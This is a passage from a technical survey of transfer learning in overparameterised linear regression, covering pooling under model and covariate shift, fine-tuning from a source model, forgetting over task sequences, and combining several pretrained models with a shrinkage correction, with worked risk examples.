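When the signal lies along the strong direction, the null risk is 25 instead of 5, so risks can be compared within a row but not between rows. For a shift of a given length, whether pooling helps depends on the shift's direction. If the tasks differ in a direction where the inputs vary a lot, the error on new inputs is large, and pooling can fail at an SSR that would be harmless with isotropic features. If the signal also lies in that direction, pooling clearly helps, because 400 examples recover a strong direction much better than 100 do.

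The last two rows differ only in the interaction term. A source coefficient larger than the target's offsets the interpolator's shrinkage, as the amplified source tasks did for copied parameters, and a smaller one adds to the shrinkage.

If the shift and the target coefficients both point in random directions, these effects average out. The interaction then tends to zero, and the risk depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and the lengths of the two vectors. Without a reason to expect such randomness, a learner cannot judge a source by its SSR alone.

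### Different inputs, same coefficients

Under covariate shift, the shift and interaction terms are zero, but the source inputs now affect both the noise and the missed signal. Song and colleagues derive the limiting risk when the two covariance matrices share their eigenvectors. The formula involves a system of equations with no simple solution, so they illustrate it with a special family of sources.

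In this family the target inputs are isotropic, and for every direction in which the source inputs have variance κ, there is another in which they have variance 1/κ. The question is whether such a source is better or worse than one whose inputs match the target's.

Whether a source whose inputs are distributed differently from the target's gives a lower or higher risk than a matching source depends only on the source's size. The risk is lower when n_S is below both p/2 and p − n_T, and higher when n_S is above p/2 but still small enough for an exact fit to the pooled data. If half the source variances are κ and half are 1/κ, the difference in risk grows steadily with κ. The risks below are for 600 features, 100 target examples, and the usual signal and noise.

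| Source examples n_S | κ = 1 | κ = 4 | κ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 3.62 |
| 300 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 400 | 5.83 | 7.50 | 18.38 |

The worked example, with n_S = 300 = p/2, falls exactly on the dividing line, where the inputs' differences have no effect.

The limit of p/2 is the number of directions in which the source inputs vary strongly. Fitting noise takes only small coefficients in these directions. With fewer than p/2 source examples, the interpolator can fit all of their noise there, which adds little error on the target, whose inputs vary less in those directions. With more, it must fit some of the noise using directions in which the source inputs hardly vary. This takes very large coefficients, and the target inputs vary enough in those directions for the coefficients to cause large errors.

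This result also requires the signal to be spread evenly across the eigenvectors. Song and colleagues don't list this condition, but their proof uses it to show that the bias stays the same, and their simulations draw coefficients that satisfy it. Without an even spread, the bias changes too. In the worked example with κ = 4, the risk is 3.67 for an even spread, 2.67 if all the signal lies in the source's strong directions, and 4.67 if it all lies in the weak ones.

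Yang and colleagues had found a similar reversal for n_T > p, but in their result covariate shift with reciprocal pairs helps until n_S exceeds n_T, and then hurts. With enough target examples to cover every direction, the target data limit the error in directions where the source inputs vary little, and extra source variance elsewhere is a net gain. Once n_S exceeds n_T, the poorly covered directions dominate the error.

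The normalisation matters in both papers because reciprocal pairs rule out a source that varies more, or less, than the target in every direction. Song and colleagues leave open the harder cases where the source's eigenvectors also differ from the target's, or where model shift and covariate shift occur together.

### Deciding from the data whether to pool

The pooling rule needs the SNR and the SSR, which a learner doesn't know. Song and colleagues estimate both from the data, using a simplified version of a method called HEDE that two of them had developed with a colleague for estimating heritability. It works in three steps:

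1. Fit each dataset with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, then add a correction that removes the bias from the penalty. Each corrected coefficient is roughly the true one plus noise of variance τ², which the lasso's residuals can estimate.
2. Subtract pτ² from the squared length of the corrected target vector. The result estimates ‖β_T‖², and the variance of the outputs minus this number estimates σ².
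3. Take the difference between the corrected source and target vectors, and subtract p(τ_S² + τ_T²) from its squared length. The result estimates ‖δ‖².

The estimates converge to the right values in large problems, but a rough calculation suggests they would be too noisy for the worked example. If the lasso sets nearly all the coefficients to zero, τ_T² is about 0.06 and τ_S² about 0.02, so the third step subtracts about 49 from a number only slightly larger. The standard error of the difference is nearly 3. The test therefore could not distinguish 0.5, the value of ‖δ‖² at an SSR of 0.1, from 0.93, the value at which pooling stops helping. Song and colleagues rely on earlier simulations of HEDE and leave testing the accuracy of the resulting choices to later work.

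They also use the estimates to choose how much target data to pool. With all n_S source examples in the pool, the best number of target examples is

p − n_S − √(p²/SNR + n_S(p − n_S)·SSR),

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example it is 32 when the tasks are identical, 15 at an SSR of 0.1, and zero from an SSR of 0.2 upwards. The rule recommends fewer target examples as the source becomes a worse guide to the target. It does so because it takes the source examples as given, and each target example then brings the pool closer to the threshold and contradicts the source more.

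Dropping source examples is usually more sensible. At an SSR of 0.1, keeping all 100 target examples and about 210 of the 300 source examples lowers the pooled risk from 4.04 to 3.72, but ridge regression on all the data reaches 2.74.

### Correcting the pooled fit with held-out target data

Song and colleagues propose a second remedy for model shift, which they call a bias-corrected estimator. They set aside part of the target data and fit the pooled interpolator to everything else. They then use ridge regression to fit the interpolator's errors on the held-out examples, and add the resulting correction to the pooled coefficients.

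This is the distance penalty of Dar and colleagues, except that it pulls the fit towards an interpolator already trained on some target data instead of towards the source model. For isotropic features, the same risk formula applies, with that interpolator's target risk in place of E and the number of held-out examples in place of n_T.

In one set of simulations, Song and colleagues held out 95 of 100 target examples and used 600 features, an SSR of 0.2 and a correction penalty of 10. With 300 source examples and the worked example's SNR of 5, the formula gives the following.

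| Method | Risk at SSR 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Pooled interpolator | 4.42 |
| Target-only interpolator | 4.37 |
| Bias-corrected, penalty 10 | 3.64 |
| Bias-corrected, best penalty (about 1.6) | 3.51 |
| Distance penalty from the source model, best penalty | 3.48 |

The correction removes most of the error that pooling adds at this SSR. But putting five target examples into the first fit doesn't help here, because the ordinary distance penalty uses all 100 target examples for the correction and does slightly better.

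In simulations across source sizes, the pooled interpolator's risk peaks at n_S = 500, where source and target examples together number 600. The corrected version's risk peaks at n_S = 595, because only five target examples enter its first fit. The pooled interpolator did better than the corrected one for small sources, over a range that widened when the SNR rose from 5 to 20. Part of that advantage comes from fixing the penalty at 10. The best penalty falls as the first fit's risk rises, so at an SNR of 20 a penalty of 10 suppresses most of the correction that the held-out examples could supply.

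## Fine-tuning the source model until it fits the target data, 2021 to 2026

People who reuse a neural network often continue training it on the new task's data, with no penalty, until it fits that data. In the linear version, gradient descent starts at the source model β̂_S and converges to the model closest to β̂_S among those that fit the target data exactly. The penalty on distance from β̂_S gives the same model as its strength α goes to zero.

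Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, took this result from earlier work on gradient descent and applied it to the case where the source model has learned β_S perfectly and the target outputs have no noise. Fine-tuning then removes the part of δ, the difference between the tasks, that lies within the span of the target inputs, so the risk depends only on the part outside that span. Kim and colleagues later covered noisy data and source models with more parameters than examples.

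### The Hastie curve with a different starting point

Write the fine-tuned model as β̂_S + u. To fit the target data, the correction u must satisfy

X_T u = y_T − X_T β̂_S = X_T(β_T − β̂_S) + ε.

Fine-tuning picks the shortest such u. This is an ordinary minimum-norm regression in which the true coefficients are β_T − β̂_S, the amount by which the source model is wrong. For isotropic features, the risk is therefore the Hastie formula with the source model's expected squared error E in place of ‖β_T‖²:

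E(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), where γ = p/n_T > 1.

Kim and colleagues reach the same result by splitting the fine-tuned model into two perpendicular parts, the target-only interpolator and the component of β̂_S perpendicular to every target input. The source data therefore affect only the directions that the target data leave undetermined. The second part also adds noise from the source data, so fine-tuning always has a higher variance than the target-only interpolator, and any gain must come from lower bias.

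For the minimum-norm source model of the worked example, E is again 3.50 without model shift, and the fine-tuned risk is 2.92 + 0.20 = 3.12. At an SSR of 0.1, E is 3.75 and the risk is 3.33. The best distance penalty lowers these risks to 3.06 and 3.27, so tuning α helps little here.

The target-only interpolator is the same method started at zero, and that starting point has a squared error of ‖β_T‖². Kim and colleagues prove that fine-tuning from the source beats it exactly when E < ‖β_T‖². The distance penalty beats tuned ridge under the same condition, which in the worked example again means an SSR below 0.6. Tuned ridge on the target data has a slightly lower error than the target-only interpolator, so fine-tuning beats it only up to an SSR of about 0.58.

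### Why fine-tuning tolerates more shift than pooling

The pooled interpolator beats the target-only one only up to an SSR of 0.187. The table splits both risks into their parts.

| Part of the risk | Pooled interpolator | Fine-tuned source model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| Noise | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| Shift, at an SSR of 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Total, no shift | 3.67 | 3.12 |
| Total, SSR 0.1 | 4.04 | 3.33 |

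Pooling fits one vector to all 400 examples, so γ = 1.5, close to the interpolation threshold. Fine-tuning solves two regressions further from their thresholds, at γ = 2 and γ = 6. The fine-tuned model also no longer has to fit the source examples, so contradictions between the datasets do not inflate its coefficients. Pooling multiplies the source model's error from the shift by 1.5, while fine-tuning multiplies it by 5/6 because the target data correct the error in the directions they cover.

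However, fine-tuning misses more of the signal than pooling does. The target inputs are not perpendicular to the source inputs, so each correction disturbs some of what the model learned from the source. The missed share is (1 − n_S/p)(1 − n_T/p), or 5/12, compared with 1/3 for pooling. If the tasks are identical and the noise is low, this difference makes pooling better. In the worked example without shift, pooling would win at any SNR above 11.6.

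### Fitting the target noise

Fine-tuning to zero error can also make a good source model worse. It improves on the unchanged source model only if

E > σ²p/(p − n_T),

which is 1.2 in the worked example. With 1,200 source examples and no shift, the source model has a risk of 1.00, and fine-tuning it raises this to 1.03.

Fine-tuning does more harm near the target's interpolation threshold, p = n_T. The source model has a risk of 3.50. Fine-tuning lowers this to 2.74 with about 279 target examples, but the risk rises again as more are added. With 500 target examples, fine-tuning gives a risk of 5.58, compared with 1.67 for the best distance penalty. The fine-tuned risk therefore peaks at p = n_T, where the model fits the target noise, and also at p = n_S, where it inherits the source model's peak.

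*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies a remedy that takes little compute, a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The two models agree in every direction that the target data miss. In the directions that the data cover, the pretrained model's errors are independent of the fine-tuned model's, which come from target noise. In the worked example, giving the fine-tuned model a weight of about 0.75 lowers the risk from 3.12 to 3.07, almost as low as the best distance penalty. With 500 target examples, the best average gives 2.43, compared with 1.67 for the best penalty. The average uses the same weight in all covered directions, whereas the penalty relies more on the target data in directions where they vary more.

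### How many source examples to use

Because fine-tuning multiplies the whole source error by 1 − n_T/p, the best number of source examples does not depend on the number of target examples. Kim and colleagues show that for an overparameterised source model it is

p − 1 − √(p(p − 1)/(SNR·(1 − SSR))),

with the SNR computed from the source noise, provided that the SSR is below 1 and the result is at least 1. In the worked example, it is about 331 without shift, 316 at an SSR of 0.1 and 220 at an SSR of 0.5. The exact number matters little near the optimum: going from 300 to 331 source examples without shift lowers the risk from 3.12 to 3.10. As with the distance penalty, a source model close to its own threshold does harm, here from 479 source examples.

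### Correlated features

With correlated features, the risk depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length. Shachaf and colleagues simulated noise-free data in 1,000 dimensions, with 50 strong directions of variance 1.5 and 950 weak ones of variance 0.3. They placed a shift of fixed length either entirely in the strong directions or entirely in the weak ones. With very few target examples, a shift in the strong directions gave the higher risk, because new inputs vary more there. With more examples the order reversed, because the target data cover the strong directions first. The risk from a shift in those directions fell to zero long before the number of examples reached 1,000.

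They also fine-tuned linear models between pairs of MNIST tasks, such as telling 2 from 3 and then 5 from 6. With 15 target examples, the squared distance between the source and target coefficients predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.68. Their risk bound, which also accounts for how the target inputs vary, had an R² of 0.89.

Kim and colleagues give bounds for noisy data and source models with few examples, when the covariances of both tasks allow benign overfitting. If the target inputs have an effective rank r₀ much smaller than n_T, the bias of the target-only interpolator is at most of order

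‖Σ_T‖ · √(r₀(Σ_T)/n_T) · ‖β_T‖².

After fine-tuning, the corresponding bound is of order

‖Σ_T‖ · √(r₀(Σ_T)/n_T) · ‖δ‖² + ‖Σ_S‖ · √(r₀(Σ_S)/n_S) · ‖β_T‖².

The few target examples are now needed only to estimate the shift, and the more plentiful source examples are used to estimate the signal. These bounds assume that the target inputs do not vary much more than the source inputs in any direction.

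Kim and colleagues' bound on the extra variance is weaker. It contains the ratio of the largest target variance to the smallest source variance, which can be large because covariances that allow benign overfitting have many tiny variances. If the strong directions have variance 50 and the weak ones 0.01, the ratio is 5,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this factor may loosen the bound, and in their simulations the variance fell quickly as features were added. They also prove that the fine-tuned risk is never below the variance of the target-only interpolator, however good the source.

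Covariate shift always helps when the source inputs have the same covariance as the target inputs, multiplied by a factor a > 1. The bias is unchanged because the source inputs span directions with the same probabilities as without the shift. The variance that the source adds falls by a factor of a, because larger inputs need smaller coefficients to fit the same noise. With a = 4, the risk in the worked example falls from 3.12 to 2.49. The gain remains, at least in the bounds, when only the leading source and target directions line up.

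Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" shift. The gain arises because the source inputs vary more while the coefficients stay the same, so each source output carries more signal for the same noise. The shift is equivalent to cutting the source noise variance to σ²/a, which also raises the best number of source examples.

### Finding the useful sources

The condition E < ‖β_T‖² depends on quantities that a learner does not know. Kim and colleagues replace it with cross-validation on the target data:

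1. Split the target examples into five equal parts. Leave out one part at a time, fit the target-only interpolator to the other four, and fine-tune each source model on the same four.
2. Average each method's squared error on the omitted parts.
3. Keep a source if its average error exceeds that of the target-only interpolator by no more than half the standard deviation of the latter's five errors.
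4. Fine-tune the models from the sources that remain on all the target data, and average them with weights proportional to one over their cross-validated errors.

If no source passes, the method returns the target-only interpolator. The margin in step 3 lets in sources that look slightly harmful, which makes sense when each part holds only a handful of examples. Kim and colleagues have not proved that the procedure finds the right sources and leave this to future work.

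The weights are fairly even because the cross-validated error includes the noise in the outputs. In the worked example, a source with no shift and one with an SSR of 0.5 would give fine-tuned risks of 3.12 and 4.16, and weights of roughly 56% and 44%. Most of the benefit comes from averaging itself. Averaging the models from three independent sources, each with 300 examples and no shift, lowers E from 3.50 to 2.00 and the fine-tuned risk from 3.12 to 1.87. More sources would reduce E further, but not below 1.25, because every source model shrinks the coefficients by half on average and averaging doesn't remove that shrinkage.

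### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested this with 25 target examples and three sources of 75 examples each, at SSRs of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. All the tasks had the same input covariance, which allows benign overfitting. The signal was strong, with ‖β_T‖² = 500 and a noise variance of 1. The table gives the average risk over 50 runs for the smallest and largest numbers of features.

| Method | 300 features | 1,000 features |
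|---|---|---|
| Target-only interpolator | 11.58 | 3.92 |
| Fine-tuned from the source with SSR 0 | 7.49 | 3.25 |
| Fine-tuned from the source with SSR 0.3 | 9.15 | 3.81 |
| Fine-tuned from the source with SSR 0.6 | 10.01 | 4.28 |
| Weighted average of fine-tuned models | 6.37 | 2.99 |
| Pooled interpolator, all three sources | 71.94 | 5.64 |

Kim and colleagues write that each fine-tuned model beat the target-only interpolator, but at 1,000 features the model from the most shifted source did slightly worse than that interpolator. The weighted average did better than any single fine-tuned model at every size they tried. The pooled interpolator's risk of 71.94 is partly due to being near the interpolation threshold, since it fits 250 examples with 300 features.

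When the pooled interpolator was fitted to only the target data and the unshifted source, its risk was 5.27 at 300 features and 2.52 at 1,000, lower than that of every fine-tuned model and of their average. This agrees with the isotropic case, where pooling misses less signal and so has the lower risk when the noise is relatively small.

In a second test, each source had its own strong directions, unrelated to the target's. At 300 features, fine-tuning from the third source gave a risk of 20.85, nearly twice that of the target data alone. The weighted average still gave 8.65 because cross-validation had excluded that source. The good sources also helped less, and at 1,000 features they gave a risk of 3.86, against 3.92 for the target data alone.

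With isotropic features, 50 target examples and a null risk of 10, the risk of all the interpolators approached the null risk as features were added. The weighted average of two fine-tuned models approached it most slowly. At 1,000 features its risk was 6.34, compared with 9.56 for the model fitted to the target data alone.

The comparison also included the stochastic gradient descent method of Wu and colleagues, which did worse than the target-only interpolator in the benign experiments. That result is hard to interpret because the step size in the original code made the method diverge in every set-up. Kim and colleagues lowered it until training was stable, but a stable step size does not necessarily give the lowest risk.

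### Tasks that share only some features

Fine-tuning every coefficient assumes that the two tasks use the same features. Ju, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Performance of Transfer Learning*, gave each task some features in common with the other and some of its own. The source model trains on its c common features and its specific ones. The target model has the c common features and f specific ones, and its true specific coefficients have squared length r_f². Ju and colleagues compared two ways to use the source model's common coefficients:

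- Option A copies and freezes them, then fits only the f specific coefficients to the target data. This is the copying method of Dar and Baraniuk.
- Option B uses them as a starting point, with zeros for the specific coefficients, and trains all c + f on the target data.

Let E_c be the expected squared error of the common coefficients. If f is larger than n_T + 1, the risks are

- option A: E_c + n_T(E_c + σ²)/(f − n_T − 1) + (1 − n_T/f)r_f²,
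- option B: (1 − n_T/(c + f))(E_c + r_f²) + n_Tσ²/(c + f − n_T − 1).

The risk of Option B follows the Hastie curve, with the total error of the starting point in place of ‖β_T‖². The formulas for the two options differ mainly in how they treat the source's errors. Option A freezes the common coefficients, so their errors act as noise in the target outputs and add more than E_c to the risk. Under Option B, the target data can partly correct those errors, so they add less than E_c. However, Option B also spreads the noise over more coefficients, and Option A learns the specific coefficients better because it uses the target data only for them.

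In the worked example, suppose a random half of the 600 features are common and their coefficients do not shift. Freezing them is the earlier case of copying a random half, with an E_c of 1.75 and a risk of 4.79. Training all the features from the same starting point lowers the risk to 3.74. Freezing would have the lower risk only if E_c were below about 0.18, a tenth of its actual value. Simulations by Ju and colleagues show the same pattern, in which freezing (their option A) was slightly better in one range of sizes when both tasks had little noise and the specific signal was large. As f grows, the two risks converge to E_c + r_f².

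If the target has more examples than c + f, option B becomes ordinary least squares on the target data and no longer depends on the source, while option A still does.

Ju and colleagues also advise assigning spare features to the source's specific part rather than the common part. An overparameterised source model spreads the noise it fits evenly over all its coefficients, and only the noise in the common ones carries over to the target model. When the source data are very noisy, leaving out a genuine common feature can even help if its coefficient is small.

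*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies models in which each coefficient is a product of trained weights. Its criterion replaces Euclidean distance from the starting point with a penalty on the absolute size of coefficients that were zero in the source model and on coefficients whose sign is opposite to the source's. A coefficient can change size without penalty if it keeps its sign, so the source model mainly supplies information about which features matter and in which direction.

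### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

A fine-tuned model usually stops fitting the source data. Suppose the source example is x = (1, 0) with y = 3 and the target example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The source model is (3, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (3.4, 0.8), which fits the target example but predicts 3.4 instead of 3 for the source example. Training on the source example again gives (3, 0.8), and then training on the target example again gives (3.08, 0.96). Each full cycle divides the distance to (3, 1), the model that fits both examples, by five.

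Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed such sequences for noise-free tasks that one coefficient vector can fit exactly. Each step projects the model onto the set of exact fits to the current task, so its distance from a joint solution never grows, but it can still predict badly on earlier tasks. Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error on the data of all tasks seen so far, and construct sequences in which it stays near its maximum. This cannot happen when the tasks repeat. If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle for k steps, forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and p/k, given bounded inputs and coefficients. If the order is random, the expected forgetting is at most p/k.

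Later work removed the dependence on the number of features. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gave the first such bounds for random orders and showed that forgetting can shrink even if no task is repeated. According to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), the best known rate at that point was k^(−1/4), and no method can do better than 1/k. That paper reaches 1/k with a distance penalty that grows stronger from task to task. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) also proves a bound of order 1/k for randomly drawn tasks.

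Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, allowed for noise and model shift, and measured forgetting as the rise in an old task's risk, which can be negative. In the worked example, with a shift perpendicular to β_T and an SSR of 0.1, the same calculation shows that fine-tuning on the target lowers the source task's risk from 3.75 to 3.41. Fine-tuning raises that risk only when the SSR is above about 0.92. In longer sequences, Lin and colleagues found that forgetting is lowest when dissimilar tasks follow one another early on, and small neural networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

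More parameters reduce forgetting because each task changes a smaller share of the directions. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that a sufficiently overparameterised model trained on two tasks in turn can keep a low risk on the first. But with isotropic features, the model also learns less from each task, and its risk approaches the null risk as features are added.

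Fitting every task exactly keeps the risk from falling to zero, even when all the tasks are identical. With 100 new examples per task and 600 features, the risk in Lin and colleagues' formula approaches 1.2 as tasks accumulate, because each task replaces some old noise with new. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) show that stopping gradient descent early lets the risk keep falling toward zero. For T tasks with the same coefficients and a fixed number of steps on each, the best fixed step size and the resulting risk both shrink roughly as ln T/T. This risk matches that of a tuned distance penalty up to a term of order 1/T. Someone expecting 1,000 tasks could find the best step size for 10 tasks and multiply it by 0.03.

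## Several pretrained models and a correction for their shrinkage, 2026

Averaging several source models removes only part of their error, because it does not remove the shrinkage that overparameterised models share. Boharon and Dar calculated how much error this adds for a learner who has m pretrained models but no source data, and proposed a correction.

### One penalty for each model

Each pretrained model β̂_j has its own task relation H_j, shift η_j and substitute H̃_j, defined as for a single source model. The target model minimises

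‖y_T − X_T b‖² + n_T α Σ_j ‖H̃_j b − β̂_j‖²,

which adds one term per model to the single-model penalty of Dar and colleagues. The solution is

(X_TᵀX_T + n_T α Σ_j H̃_jᵀH̃_j)⁻¹(X_Tᵀy_T + n_T α Σ_j H̃_jᵀβ̂_j).

Boharon and Dar require the sum of the matrices H̃_jᵀH̃_j to be invertible, but the individual matrices don't have to be. Two source models that each depend on a different half of the target's coefficients would together satisfy the condition.

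If the learner sets every H̃_j to the identity, the m penalties add up to m‖b − β̄‖² plus a constant, where β̄ is the average of the pretrained models. The method is then the ordinary distance penalty, centred on the average model and m times as strong. The earlier risk formula still holds, with E now the expected squared error of the average model.

Boharon and Dar's asymptotic theorem gives the test error for any substitutes H̃_j. They let p, n_T and all the source sizes grow in fixed proportions while m stays fixed. They assume that the target coefficients are drawn at random with equal variance, the source inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the model shifts η_j are independent of each other with mean zero. The target inputs may be correlated, and each source may have its own H_j, size and noise level.

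The theorem's error formula has one term for each model and one for each pair of models. The pair terms come from errors that two models share, and there are m(m − 1) of them, so they dominate once m is large.

### What averaging cannot remove

In the worked example without model shift, the source model's squared error of 3.50 splits into a bias of 1.25, from halving the coefficients, and a variance of 2.25. The source inputs span a random half of the directions, which contributes 1.25 of the variance, and the source noise contributes the other 1.00. The average of m independent models has the same bias but only 1/m of the variance, so its squared error is

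1.25 + 2.25/m.

With ρ = n_S/p and any number of source examples below p, the general formula is

(1 − ρ)²‖β_T‖² + (1/m)[ρ(1 − ρ)‖β_T‖² + ρ‖δ‖² + σ_S²n_S/(p − n_S)].

Only the first term remains when m is large. In the worked example, the best total penalty, σ²p/E, then levels off at 480 and the target risk at 1.14.

Boharon and Dar prove this pattern for isotropic inputs and known rotations H_j. With more source examples than features, each model is unbiased, and the target risk goes to zero as the number of models grows. With fewer examples than features, the risk stays above zero however many models the learner uses.

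More models still help a great deal at first, and they make negative transfer less likely. The penalty beats tuned ridge on the target data when

‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(|p − n_S| − 1) < ‖β_T‖²·[m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ)],

with ρ set to 1 for underparameterised models. In the worked example, a single model helps only up to an SSR of 0.6, but two models help up to about 2.1. This generous limit depends on the shifts being independent, so that they partly cancel.

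### Rescaling the models

Since the shrinkage factor is known, the learner can correct for it. Boharon and Dar set H̃_j to (n_S/p)·I for each overparameterised model, so that the penalty compares β̂_j with a shrunken copy of the target model. This is the same as multiplying β̂_j by p/n_S, apart from a change in the penalty's strength. If the learner knows H_j, it can set H̃_j to (n_S/p)·H_j instead, which makes the fitted target model unbiased.

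The multiplication removes the bias but increases the variance by a factor of (p/n_S)², which is 4 in the worked example. The corrected average therefore has a squared error of 9/m. The table compares the two versions without model shift, using the best penalty for each.

| Source models m | Error of average, uncorrected | Error of average, corrected | Target risk, uncorrected | Target risk, corrected |
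|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 9.00 | 3.06 | 7.67 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 4.50 | 2.11 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |

Correcting a single model is a bad mistake, since the resulting target risk of 7.67 is well above the null risk of 5. The correction pays from six models on. The general condition, for rotations and equally good sources, is

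(‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(p − n_S − 1))·(p/n_S + 2p/(p − n_S)) < (m − 1 − p/n_S)·‖β_T‖².

The left-hand side is positive, so the correction can help only if m exceeds 1 + p/n_S. Independent shifts with an SSR of 0.1 raise the number of models needed in the worked example from six to seven.

The size of the sources matters more. The learner needs six models if each has 200 or 300 source examples, ten if each has 100, and 19 if each has 500. With 100 examples, the correction multiplies the variance by 36. With 500, the models shrink the coefficients by only a sixth, so there is little bias to remove, but their variance is large because they are close to the interpolation threshold.

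Even the corrected average uses the source data inefficiently. With ten sources, its risk is 0.90, whereas least squares on their 3,000 pooled examples would give 0.25. Without source noise, the corrected average would still have an error of 5/m, although the 600 examples from two sources would determine the coefficients exactly. The inefficiency arises because the learner has only the fitted coefficients and so must rescale every direction alike.

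### Choosing the factor on validation data

Computing the factor n_S/p requires the number of source examples, which the publisher of a pretrained model may not disclose. The factor is also wrong when the source inputs are correlated. In the earlier version of the worked example with 20 strong directions of variance 50, an interpolator with 300 examples recovers 98% of a strong coefficient and 48% of a weak one. Doubling the interpolator to correct for shrinkage would make the strong coefficients nearly twice their true values. If the signal lies in those directions, the error from this overshoot alone is about 4.6, almost as large as the null risk.

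Boharon and Dar therefore propose setting every H̃_j to ρ̃·I and choosing ρ̃ and α together on validation data. A single number cannot correct each direction separately, but estimating a factor for each direction would require the source covariance, which the learner does not have.

A chosen ρ̃ above 1 shrinks the source models further, which again amounts to adding a ridge penalty. In the worked example without shift, the best value is

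ρ̃ = 0.5 + 0.9/m.

The best ρ̃ is 1.4 for a single model, which matches the best linear estimator's scale of 0.71. It falls to 0.95 for two models and approaches the full correction of 0.5 as the number of models grows. With the best ρ̃, the target risk is 1.06 for six models and 0.71 for ten, compared with 1.36 and 0.83 under the full correction, so a learner who can tune ρ̃ accurately has no reason to use the full correction.

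### The experiments

Boharon and Dar simulated tasks with 128 features, a target noise variance of 0.1 and up to 20 pretrained models. They varied the number of source examples so that the source parameter ratio p/n_S ran from 0.1 to 5.1, and averaged the errors over 2,000 runs. The results closely matched the asymptotic theorem.

The experiments used three kinds of H_j: the identity, projections onto random subspaces, and a matrix that shrinks some components a thousand times more than others. With the identity substituted for H_j, two or three models did much better than one, and in some settings they beat ridge where a single model did worse than ridge. Going from 10 models to 20 helped little, even where the error was still far above the noise level.

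To find the source of the remaining error, they separated bias from variance by redrawing the datasets 50 times for each of 150 target coefficient vectors. The bias of overparameterised models did not fall as models were added without the correction. With the correction, the bias fell but the variance rose, sometimes enough to make the correction harmful. Adding models then reduced the variance. When every source had the same badly conditioned H_j and the learner used the identity instead, the resulting bias remained however many models were added, with or without the correction.

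The correction needed more models when the noise was higher. With 32 target examples, it helped only with 20 models, the largest number tried, when the source noise variance and σ_η² were both 0.5. When both were 0.05, five or ten models were enough. As the source models became more overparameterised, the gain first grew, then shrank and could become a loss.

They tested the validation method with correlated inputs, where the correlation between two features halved with each step between them. They chose ρ̃ and α by five-fold cross-validation, because a large separate validation set would have favoured the method, which has two settings to tune, over ridge, which has one. Over 100 runs, the chosen ρ̃ fell below 1 when there were enough overparameterised models, as the isotropic theory predicts. It could exceed 1 when there were few models or when the models were underparameterised. They also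 ran the experiment with more strongly correlated source inputs, with correlations of up to 0.98 between neighbouring features.

All of these data were synthetic and Gaussian. For correlated source inputs and unknown H_j, the support for the correction is purely empirical.

### Sources that differ in quality

Boharon and Dar also ran experiments that mixed sources of different relevance. Of 20 models, up to 10 came from tasks that kept only a random quarter of the target's dimensions, and the others came from tasks that kept three quarters.

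Such tasks cause a second kind of shrinkage, which the factor p/n_S does not correct. A projection that keeps three quarters of the dimensions multiplies the coefficients by 0.75 when averaged over many random subspaces. If all the sources have projections of this size, the corrected average of many models still misses about 6% of the signal. If half of them keep only a quarter of the dimensions instead, the average factor falls to 0.5 and the missing share rises to 25%. A factor chosen on validation data could in principle correct both kinds of shrinkage.

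A model shift that all the sources share is more troublesome, and the theory excludes it by assuming independent shifts. Hospitals that all treat the same related disease, for example, would probably produce models with similar errors. In the worked example, if all the sources have the same shift δ, perpendicular to β_T, the squared error of the corrected average tends to ‖δ‖² as the number of models grows, while that of the uncorrected average tends to (‖β_T‖² + ‖δ‖²)/4. If the SSR is above one third, the correction then doesn't help with any number of models.

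The method also gives every model the same penalty weight α. Combined with the correction by n_S/p, this weights each corrected model in proportion to (n_S/p)², so models with more source examples have more influence. That is usually sensible, but it fails near the interpolation threshold. Suppose the learner has five source models trained on 300 examples each and five trained on 580 each, only 20 short of the threshold. After correction, the 580-example models have a squared error of about 31 each, compared with 9 for the 300-example models, yet each gets almost four times as much weight. The combined error is 3.96, while the five 300-example models alone would give 1.80 and the best weights for all ten would give 1.40.

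Separate penalty weights would avoid this, but the learner would have to choose m of them from a small target dataset.

### Other ways to combine sources

Statisticians had met the same shrinkage in distributed computing, where several sites each hold part of one dataset and send only their fitted coefficients to a central server. Dobriban and Sheng (2019), in *WONDER*, derived the best weights for combining ridge regressions from such sites. These weights add up to more than one because each ridge estimate is too small on average, so a plain or weighted average is suboptimal. In the worked example without shift, the best weight for one tuned ridge model with 300 examples is exactly 1, while the weights for six such models add up to about 2.1. When Dobriban and Sheng split a dataset of songs 100 ways, they lost only 5% of prediction accuracy. Their setting is easier than transfer, since every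 site has the same true coefficients.

Unlike a single penalty weight, the cross-validation step of Kim and colleagues protects against a harmful source. But their weights add up to one, so the shared shrinkage remains. Their step could be combined with the shrinkage correction. With ten equally good sources in the worked example, fine-tuning from the uncorrected average gives a target risk of 1.43, compared with 0.95 from the corrected average.

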